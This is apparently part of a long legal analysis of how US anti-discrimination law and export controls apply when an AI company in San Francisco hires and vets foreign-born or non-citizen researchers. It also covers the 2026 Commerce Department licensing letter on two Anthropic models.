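The Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) applies to employers with five or more staff and forbids discrimination based on race, ancestry and national origin, among other grounds. State regulations define national origin to include characteristics that people associate with a country, such as a name or an accent, and marriage to someone from that country. Rejecting someone born in America because the candidate's husband is Chinese would therefore be national-origin discrimination.

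FEHA does not list citizenship or immigration status. But its regulations forbid employers to discriminate by immigration status unless they can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it. They also forbid citizenship requirements that are a pretext for national origin discrimination or have that effect. A company could argue that the immigration status rule goes further than FEHA allows. Until a court agrees, a policy against visa holders is risky in California even though section 1324b permits it.

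As under section 1981, damages have no cap. Candidates have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and can ask for immediate permission to sue.

### Four policies

The table covers four policies the San Francisco company might consider for the research post, assuming that no law or government contract requires any of them.

| Policy | Title VII | Section 1324b | Section 1981 in California | FEHA |
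|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one born in China (excludes A and C) | Illegal | Does not apply, because Title VII covers origin claims against an employer of this size | Illegal if the real target is Chinese ancestry | Illegal |
| US citizens only (excludes B and C) | Legal unless its purpose or effect is to discriminate by origin | Illegal toward B while B is a protected individual, legal toward C | Probably illegal toward both | Probably illegal toward both |
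| US citizens and permanent residents only (excludes C) | Legal on the same condition | Legal toward C, illegal toward refugees and people granted asylum | Probably illegal, but less certain | Probably illegal |
| Extra interviews for Chinese nationals (affects C) | Probably illegal | Does not protect C, but would protect most Chinese citizens with green cards | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |

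The ban on people born in China is the easiest to judge. It would exclude A, a US citizen, because of a birthplace A cannot change, but would admit a Chinese citizen born in Singapore. The company could not defend the ban by pointing to its many employees of Chinese descent born in California, because Title VII defines national origin partly by birthplace.

A company might adopt the citizens-only policy because it resembles the federal clearance rule. *Espinoza* protects the policy from most Title VII claims. But B would have a strong case under section 1324b, and both B and C could argue under section 1981 that the company had denied them the same right to make contracts as citizens.

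Admitting permanent residents removes B's complaint, but the policy still excludes refugees and people granted asylum who do not yet have green cards. Section 1324b protects them as fully as it protects citizens, which a company could easily overlook. An Iranian engineer with asylum but no green card, for example, would have a good claim.

C's case against the third policy is harder. The company could argue that it does not discriminate against non-citizens because it hires some of them, although the majority in *Rajaram* thought that favoring "some subset of noncitizens" over citizens would break the law, and the same logic suggests that an employer cannot lawfully disfavor a subset either. C also could not start work without a new petition from the company. If the company does not sponsor visas for any job, it could turn C away to avoid the cost and paperwork, which is easier to defend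 than a rule based on fear of visa holders.

The company has singled out citizens of one country for extra interviews, and nearly all of them also have their origin there. This is close to the example in *Espinoza* of choosing among foreigners by background, even though the company might say that it goes by passports and not by origin. The interviews look milder than a ban because they don't automatically exclude anyone.

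C must also show that the extra interview caused enough harm to support a claim. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a police officer's transfer, the Supreme Court held that an employee must show only "some harm" to the terms of employment, which need not be serious. C could easily meet that test if the extra interview led to rejection. If C passed and got the job on the same terms as everyone else, the claim would be much weaker.

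The company could avoid the problem by interviewing every candidate for access to the weights in the same way. It would also have to make sure interviewers did not spend ten minutes with an applicant from Ohio and two hours with A.

### Enforcement since 2025

Since 2025, the federal agencies that enforce these laws have concentrated on employers they accuse of preferring foreign workers. That February, Andrea Lucas, then acting chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), promised more investigations and lawsuits over "illegal preferences against American workers", SHRM reported. In November, the EEOC (2025) published a one-page guide for American workers, and Lucas called the bias "a large-scale problem in multiple industries". Law360's *What To Know As EEOC Drills Down On Anti-American Bias* calls this focus a major break from the commission's past approach and reports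 that some attorneys think it overstates the problem.

The EEOC's guide gives a job advertisement with the words "H-1B preferred" as an example of illegal bias, according to Manatt's *EEOC Focuses on National Origin Discrimination Against Americans*. The EEOC also counts a preference for "workers with a particular visa status" as national-origin discrimination, as quoted in Mondaq's *What Employers Need to Know About Anti-American Bias in the Workplace*.

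This position is hard to reconcile with *Espinoza*, because a visa is not a national origin. If an employer may require citizenship without discriminating by origin, a preference for visa holders should not automatically count as origin discrimination either. The commission would have a better argument if the employer used the visa to recruit from one country, such as India, where most H-1B holders were born. Citizens such as Rajaram have a more natural claim under section 1324b or section 1981, because those claims do not depend on where the citizen was born.

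The commission has taken its new approach to court. *Recruiter for Mountain View company sued over alleged discrimination against American worker* (Bensen, October 2026) reported that the commission was suing a recruiting agency for failing to refer an American applicant to a Silicon Valley company. The commission has also sued a grocery chain, 99 Ranch Market, for allegedly replacing staff because they were not Chinese (Romero, 2026, *EEOC sues 99 Ranch Market, alleges bias against non-Chinese workers*). The legal principle in the grocery case would also protect A, because it bars employers from excluding Chinese workers as well as from favoring them.

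In 2025 the Justice Department relaunched the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which enforces section 1324b. In the first settlement, a recruiting firm paid the department $71,916 over a preference for H-1B holders. A later settlement involved an employer whose AI tool had written job advertisements limited to people on certain visas. The department said it would not tolerate discrimination "no matter who — or what — drafts a job advertisement", a warning relevant to AI companies that use their own models to recruit.

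Most of the larger cases concern green cards. To sponsor an employee for one through the usual route, known as PERM, a company generally must first advertise the job and show that no qualified US worker is available. The company often wants to keep a visa holder who already has the job, so it has a reason to hope that nobody else applies.

In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated against U.S. workers (*Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*). The case involved fewer than ten jobs. The department said that OpenAI had left them off its public careers page, made applicants mail paper forms and advertised on the radio late at night. The settlement includes $1.2 million in penalties and $2 million in back pay, and requires OpenAI to accept electronic applications in future.

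Other technology companies have faced similar claims. The department sued the software company Cloudera (Justice Department, *Civil Rights Division Sues Cloudera for Excluding U.S. Workers*), and the grocery delivery company Instacart agreed to pay $5 million (KQED, *Instacart to Pay $5 Million Over Alleged Hiring Discrimination Against US-Born Employees*). By October 21, 2026, Morrison Foerster, a law firm that defends such employers, had counted 15 settlements in a year.

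The Labor Department has gone further and stopped processing some companies' applications. On October 8 it suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms from the PERM program over alleged fraud, according to Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). A suspension could hurt an AI company more than a fine, because researchers who cannot get green cards may leave for a rival that can still sponsor them.

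The Justice Department also brought PERM cases under earlier administrations. Facebook, now Meta, settled one in 2021 for $14.25 million in penalties and compensation, and Apple settled another in 2023 for up to $25 million. By the time the department announced that workers had received a record $18.25 million in back pay from Apple, it had obtained eleven settlements since the relaunch. It now pursues more employers and gives more of its attention to this one kind of discrimination. Some of its earlier settlements were with employers that had wrongly excluded non-citizens while trying to comply with export law.

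### What a company that prefers citizens still risks

A citizens-only policy would still be legally risky, even though federal officials are probably less likely than before to bring a case on C's behalf. Congress has not changed the statutes, and "US workers" in the PERM rules include permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. B therefore belongs to the group that the Justice Department says it is protecting. If a company rejected B for not being a citizen, it would break the same section that OpenAI allegedly broke by favoring visa holders.

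The candidates can also bring claims without the government's support. B can bring a section 1324b complaint if the Justice Department declines to. A can file a charge with the EEOC, wait 180 days and then request a notice that allows a private lawsuit, even if the commission does not pursue the case. All three can sue under FEHA if a policy affects them, and so can the state's Civil Rights Department, which does not answer to the president.

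Section 1981 is the most useful statute for a class action because lawyers can go straight to court on behalf of everyone a policy has excluded. Such suits are independent of government enforcement. Rajaram filed his in May 2022, about seven months after Meta settled with the Justice Department over similar practices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In February 2025, the trial court again refused to dismiss the case. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said he hoped the case would help remedy favoritism toward visa workers across the industry (Stempel, *Meta Must Face Lawsuit Claiming It Prefers Cheaper Foreign Workers*, 2025). In September 2025, the judge narrowed the case but let a former employee and four job applicants continue with class claims (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Platforms Citizenship Bias Class Suit Trimmed, But Lives On*, 2025).

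Non-citizens could bring the same kind of suit against an AI company that reserved its research jobs for citizens. A written citizens-only policy would prove the company's preference, whereas Rajaram has to prove a preference that Meta denies.

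## Foreign persons and deemed exports

Export law can require a company to treat C differently from A and B. Under the deemed-export rule, showing certain technology to a foreign citizen in San Francisco counts as sending it to that person's country, so the company may need a government license before C can open a particular file. The rule does not apply to A or B. It does not let a company reserve jobs for citizens, although several employers have thought it did.

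In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the rule in a new way by requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The order covered Anthropic's own employees.

### What counts as a release

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

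A release happens when a foreign person learns the technology through inspection, conversation or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. The company releases a restricted chip design if a colleague explains it to C at a whiteboard, but not if C walks past a locked server cabinet. BIS has also said that giving a person access to a file is not a release until the person opens it, but a company that gave C the password and kept no logs would find it hard to prove that C never looked.

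The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version a computer runs. C may therefore use a finished program at work even if reading its source code would require a license.

"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and most commercial technology is unrestricted. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which identifies controlled items, and a chart of the countries for which each item needs a license. Sharing the same file may require a license for C but not for a German colleague. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, lists chip designs, manufacturing processes and encryption among the fields where technology companies are most exposed. An AI company that designs its own chips therefore has more to check than one that only rents computing power.

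Published information is exempt, so C may read any paper, public code or downloadable model weights available to everyone without restriction. A related exemption covers basic research that the researchers intend to publish. Universities rely on it heavily, but a frontier AI company that keeps its best results secret mostly cannot use it.

### Who is a foreign person

Export law treats an individual as a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a permanent resident, or another protected individual under section 1324b, the immigration statute on citizenship discrimination. The deemed-export rule therefore does not cover refugees or people granted asylum, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes.

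Only C is a foreign person. A is a US citizen, so A's birth in China is irrelevant. B's Saudi citizenship is also irrelevant, because B is a permanent resident and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the rule does not apply to permanent residents. B could lose the protection of section 1324b by waiting too long to apply for citizenship, but would still not become a foreign person, because the export definition lists permanent residents separately from people protected by that section.

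Under the EAR, a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country a release to them counts as an export to. If C later became a Canadian citizen, the company could treat a release to C as an export to Canada.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They cover weapons and the technical data needed to make or use them. They treat releasing that data to a foreign person as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

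| Person | Foreign person? | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | None |
| B | No | None | None |
| C | Yes | China | China |
| C, after becoming a Canadian citizen | Yes | Canada | Canada and China |
| An Iranian engineer with asylum in the United States | No | None | None |

Under the ITAR, past citizenships matter only for people who are foreign persons today. A company therefore can't cite the ITAR as a reason to reconsider A, even if A once held a Chinese passport. C would face a serious obstacle even with a Canadian passport, because the State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals, according to Just Security.

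### A license for one employee

Suppose the research post includes work on a restricted chip design. The company must first classify the design and check whether the control list requires a license for China. An exception in the regulations may remove the need for a license when the employee is a citizen of a partner country, but according to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

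The company then applies to BIS for a license covering only C. The application includes C's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it should not. The State, Defense and Energy Departments also review license applications. C cannot have access to the chip design while the application is pending, and an approval may come with conditions on how C works.

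The company must address the question before C starts, because C needs an H-1B visa. In the visa petition, the employer certifies either that it needs no export license for the technology it will release to the worker, or that it will get one before giving the worker access. Upadhyay warns against treating this as a routine checkbox. The answer depends on the job, so a certification that was correct when C joined a language model team could be out of date if C moved to the chip team.

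Upadhyay puts the civil penalty under the EAR at roughly $374,000 or more per violation. Willful violations can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Technology control plans

Companies usually manage these duties through a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may reach export-controlled technology and how the company checks access. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

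Under the plan, the San Francisco company might keep the chip design in a separate repository that C's account cannot open, hold chip meetings in a room with its own badge reader, and name the manager who decides when C's access may change. C could still work on everything else. The plan would not restrict A or B, because the company needs no license to show them anything in the repository.

Defense contractors and chipmakers have used these plans for decades. A conventional plan controls stored files, but a capable AI model can write new technical information on request. Just Security argues that some of this output could itself be controlled technology, so a foreign employee might obtain it without opening a restricted file. It recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the responses.

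The risk is greatest in safety testing, when companies test whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network before they release it. If C ran such a test and the model gave a good answer, the company might have released controlled information to C. Nobody can be sure beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Just Security suggests keeping certain employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from the model in general.

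That seems a sensible compromise, since most research on a model has nothing to do with weapons, but it could keep C from work that matters for a career in AI safety. The company should also make sure that managers do not exclude A for having a Chinese name, since the export rules would not justify it.

### What export law does not permit

Section 1324b's ban on citizenship discrimination does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires such discrimination, or where the attorney general has found it essential for doing business with a government agency. Companies handling controlled technology have sometimes read this exception as permission to hire only citizens.

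The EAR and the ITAR require a license before a company shows some technology to a foreign person, but neither governs whom the company hires. Their definition of "foreign person" also excludes everyone protected by section 1324b. If the company rejects B, or an Iranian engineer with asylum, it therefore cannot claim that the deemed-export rule required it to. It would need some other requirement, such as a defense contract that limits particular work to citizens.

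In an April 2023 fact sheet, the Justice Department told employers that export laws do not require or authorize them to limit jobs to citizens, and that they should keep export checks separate from the Form I-9 check. A company relying on the fact sheet should confirm that the department has not withdrawn it. The fact sheet only explained the statute and regulations, which would still bind employers if it were withdrawn.

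The department announced the fact sheet together with a settlement in which General Motors paid a $365,000 civil penalty. According to the department, the company had combined its export check with the I-9 process and made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. General Motors did not need a passport from someone like B for the export check, because it only had to know that the new employee was a permanent resident.

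In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 over an even stricter policy. It had kept non-citizens, and US citizens with a second citizenship, off a project involving ITAR documents. Dual US citizens are not foreign persons either.

The best-known case, which ended without a decision, began in August 2023, when the Justice Department sued SpaceX, the rocket company run by xAI founder Elon Musk. The department alleged that between 2018 and 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs and refused to hire them. It also alleged that the company had claimed export law let it hire only citizens and permanent residents. Musk wrote in 2020 that US law required "at least a green card" for a job at SpaceX.

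SpaceX denied discriminating and sued in Texas, arguing that the administrative judge assigned to the department's case held office unconstitutionally. A federal judge found that this argument would probably succeed and halted the administrative case in November 2023. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the department moved to drop the case. No judge ruled on the hiring policy, so other companies can't rely on the outcome as precedent, and a private applicant could still bring a similar claim.

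General Motors' whole discrimination penalty was slightly less than the maximum civil fine for a single export violation. A cautious export lawyer may therefore prefer to exclude too many people, particularly if someone else in the company handles discrimination complaints.

A company can avoid most of the trouble by asking everyone offered the post one question, separately from the I-9: "Are you a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person granted asylum?" A and B can both answer yes without saying which status they hold, and that ends their export check. The company then asks only C, who answers no, about citizenships and residency abroad.

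### How far C's position differs

Section 1324b does not protect C, so it does not stop the company from rejecting C to avoid the trouble of getting an export license. California law might stop it, because the exception in the state's regulations covers only what federal immigration law requires, and export rules are not immigration law. The company would have to argue instead that federal export law overrides the state rule.

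That argument is a strong reason to deny C access to a file that C may not legally see. It is a much weaker reason for not hiring C, especially if the controlled files are a small part of the job or the company never applied for a license. If almost all the work involved the restricted chip design and BIS had refused a license, the company would have a good defense, because C could not lawfully do the job.

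The company should also apply the rule evenly. If C and a Russian colleague both need a license for the same design, and the company applies for the Russian but tells C not to bother, the company is causing the difference in treatment, not the regulations. C could then sue for national-origin discrimination under Title VII.

### Whether model weights are controlled

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain advanced AI models to the export control list. This meant that exporting model weights could require a license for the first time.

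ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control applied to unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or individual calculations. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a license. BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and partners and refused them elsewhere. The control excluded closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would have risen as companies released stronger open models.

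An exception in the rule allowed deemed exports without a license to a "permanent regular employee" of a company headquartered in the United States or a listed country. "Permanent" described the job, not the worker's immigration status. C could probably have worked with the weights without a license, but a visiting researcher or short-term contractor from China might have needed one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026. The rescission removed the control list's entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

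The San Francisco company therefore generally needs no license to give C access to the weights of an ordinary commercial model. This is odd, since it may need one to show C a drawing of a chip worth far less than the model. But the weights remain subject to the EAR even though they are not on the list, so the company still needs a license if it knows they are going to a forbidden user, such as a foreign military intelligence service. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter.

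### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic announced the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026) quotes the letter as requiring an individual license to export or transfer the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign employees in San Francisco as well as customers in Paris.

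Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because the department informs one company that it needs a license the published rules don't otherwise require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, but the article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

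The letter did not describe the security problem in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It also said the company had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's view that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously.

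Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. It also had to keep its foreign employees from using them. A researcher in C's position could have lost access on a Friday evening to a model they had spent months helping to build.

The order may not have covered someone in B's position. Anthropic's statement referred to "foreign national" employees, which in everyday speech includes a Saudi citizen with a green card. The letter used the term "foreign person", which under the regulations excludes permanent residents. If Lutnick meant the term in its usual legal sense, Anthropic could have let its permanent residents continue. In that case, an employer that locked B out because of a news report about "foreign nationals" would have gone further than the order required, and B might have a claim for citizenship discrimination under section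 1981.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four more days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

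The controls on both models lasted 18 days. Lutnick withdrew them on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement). The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had made commitments on finding and dealing with security problems.

### The legal arguments

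Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

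The government had some legal support, since the 2018 Act expressly mentions informing a person of a license requirement as one form of interim control. Mayer Brown also thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence.

The most common objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if the person receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

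This objection is stronger for customers than for researchers. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but C might read the training code or copy the weights, which is much closer to an ordinary deemed export. A recruiter on a visa who only uses the model to draft emails is in the same position as a customer.

Mayer Brown raises a further problem with treating a model as technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. A plan for a jet engine is clearly information for producing a jet engine, but it is harder to say what item a general-purpose model is information for.

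The second ground also fits the order badly, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the license requirement applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Germans. A letter limited to Chinese and Russian citizens would have been easier to defend under that regulation. It would also have been worse for C, who would have lost access while most other foreign colleagues kept it.

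Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the procedure in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

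At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from license applications (S&P Global, 2026). That reasonably describes how BIS normally uses such letters. But the letter also relied on the statute on emerging technologies, which has its own procedure, and Kessler's reasoning does not explain why the department could ignore that procedure.

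The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many more models, because other labs' models also have advanced hacking abilities.

### The lawsuit and what came after

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On June 23, before the controls ended, it sued the government in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026) and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

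The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. It also made a ruling on the legal questions less likely, because judges often dismiss a case when there is no longer an order to block. They can let the case continue if the government might issue such an order again, and Kessler gave Legion some support on that point by telling the House committee that BIS still has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

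In an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration whether it would again use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and on what legal authority. They also asked how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees it had found to pose no security risk, and what chance a company would have to reply before or after an order. The June letters had not settled any of these questions.

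The November rule did not settle these questions either. Its main new restrictions concern chips. For example, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. BIS regulated that form of remote access by controlling the hardware. The rule removed the old entry for model weights without replacing it, so no general control takes the place of the June letter.

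Another company could therefore receive a similar letter with no warning. It cannot apply for licenses before the requirement exists, but it can keep an accurate record of which employees are foreign persons and make sure it can switch off their access to individual models. If it has done neither when a letter arrives, a manager may have to decide within hours whom to lock out, and may well rely on names and birthplaces.

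## Foreign ties as a test in place of nationality

A company can ask about a researcher's foreign ties instead of their birthplace. Foreign ties are the contacts, travel, money and obligations that connect a person to another country. Suppose one researcher was born in China and has no ties there except retired parents, while another was born in Ohio and draws a salary from a Chinese university. A birthplace rule would exclude the first and admit the second, and a rule about foreign salaries would do the reverse.

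A test based on foreign ties is easier to defend than a nationality rule, but it can still be illegal. People born abroad usually have more foreign ties, so the test affects them more, and an employer could use it to hide that it is choosing people by origin.

### The "substantive contacts" test

The best-known legal model is section 126.18 of the ITAR, the State Department's rules on weapons technology. It applies to foreign companies that lawfully receive unclassified American military technology. For example, a French company may want to show missile drawings to an engineer who is a citizen of both France and China. Until 2011, such a company in effect had to collect its employees' nationalities and countries of birth. According to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), the State Department changed the rules because the old approach created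 paperwork and conflicted with foreign human rights, privacy and labor laws.

The French company can now rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have the engineer sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The text in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists these contacts:

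- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payments from it
- any other act that suggests the person might pass the technology on

Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but if an employee has substantive contacts with people from certain countries, including China, the company must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. A Chinese citizen who phones family in Shanghai every week is in continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so for someone like C the test could work much like a nationality ban. The test is also vague. DDTC, the State Department office that administers the ITAR, calls it "a discretionary standard" and lets a company that is still unsure write to it with questions.

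The test also has gaps. Saudi Arabia is not a restricted country under the ITAR, so the test would not cover the contacts with a Saudi royal that prosecutors allege in the OpenAI case.

The company in San Francisco cannot use section 126.18, which does not cover American employers. It can borrow the list of questions, but C would still need a license to see ITAR data.

### How clearance adjudicators weigh foreign ties

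Two of the thirteen guidelines in SEAD-4, the federal directive on clearances, deal with foreign ties. The guideline on foreign influence covers contacts or interests abroad that could create a conflict of interest or expose a person to pressure, as Tully Legal's *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work* explains. The adjudicator considers which country is involved, what the relatives do and how close they are to the applicant. A father in military intelligence raises more concern than parents who taught at a village school. Strong ties to the United States can outweigh the concern.

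The guideline on foreign preference covers conduct, such as working for a foreign government against US interests. Under the 2005 version, using foreign citizenship rights counted against an applicant, and even holding a current foreign passport could be disqualifying. ClearanceJobs (2017) called the revision of this guideline the only major change in SEAD-4. Dual citizenship is now a problem only if it conflicts with US interests or the person tries to hide it.

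An applicant who has done nothing to favor another country can still be denied a security clearance because of ties to it. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026), a Defense Department administrative judge found no disqualifying fact under foreign preference but did not find enough to outweigh the concerns about foreign influence.

Henderson (2019) notes that the foreign influence guideline particularly affects naturalized citizens and people whose parents immigrated. A company that copies the guideline reproduces this imbalance and, unlike an agency, may have to justify the result in court.

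### Vetting that depends on access

In their July 2026 Just Security article on vetting foreign AI talent, Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, and Tim Schnabel propose three levels of vetting, with more thorough vetting for employees who could do more damage.

| Employees | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | A check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted people |
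| Staff who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A review of substantive contacts, modeled on section 126.18 |
| The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and a judgment that adapts the SEAD-4 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, foreign preference and finances |

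A recruiter would face only the first level. The research post that A, B and C want would fall under the third level if the researcher could copy the weights, but arguably the second if the researcher could only run experiments on them. A company could therefore spare many people the deepest checks by restricting what their accounts can do.

The scheme's weak point is who would get the deeper reviews. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about employees who are foreign persons in the export-law sense. If the company reviewed only those employees, C would have to explain every trip abroad, while an American colleague with the same access would not have to explain any. The article's section on employment law is mostly about background reports and doesn't address this problem. The company can avoid the problem by giving everyone in the same post the same review.

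The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, has drafted a stricter standard. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts every position in one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights.

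Staff at every level would fill in a "Private SF-86" modeled on the government's form. At the third level, they would also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would give notice of travel, and both they and their references would be interviewed. The fifth would add restrictions after they leave. The company would screen people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

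These rules depend on the position, so they would treat A, C and the candidate from Ohio alike. But an employer that gave everyone the long questionnaire would find it hard to justify for a recruiter, and California law forbids some of the questions on the original. Khawam and Schnabel's lighter check for most staff is better on both counts.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard and whether private vetting can be good enough at all. A later wording of the rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, would let companies either use the five levels on their own or form a partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The partnership would give more assurance but might need a new law.

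### Neutral rules, selective rules and proxies

A neutral rule applies to everyone in a post. For example, a company might ask all candidates whether a foreign government or state-funded institution has paid them in the past five years, and treat every yes the same way. This is not intentional discrimination, so a rejected candidate would have to rely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one protected group.

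A company that asks only people born abroad about foreign payments is discriminating by national origin, even if the question is sensible. It cannot defend itself by saying that it rejected people for the payments rather than their birthplace, because it used birthplace to choose whom to ask.

A company might also apply a rule to everyone but choose it because it tracks origin. Suppose a manager writes, "We can't exclude Chinese applicants, so let's exclude anyone who uses WeChat", the messaging app that most people in China use. The rule would also exclude a few other people, but the message shows that the company meant to discriminate. Without such a message, a court would look at how well the rule fits its stated purpose. A rule that counted calls to grandparents in China but ignored consulting fees from Chinese companies would look suspicious.

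Employers who copy the ITAR list face an added risk in California. The state's definition of national origin includes association with people of a national origin group, so rejecting someone for contact with "nationals" of China is close to direct discrimination. Asking about foreign officials, payments and obligations would be safer, and these are more relevant to spying than a person's friendships.

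### Disparate impact step by step

The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991.

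A claim has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out before arguing for a narrower version:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Pointing to an unbalanced workforce is not enough.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
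3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A hypothetical company flags all employees who are in regular contact with someone living abroad and denies them access to a project.

| | Born abroad | Born in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the rule | 60 | 10 |
| Cleared | 40 | 90 |
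| Clearance rate | 40% | 90% |

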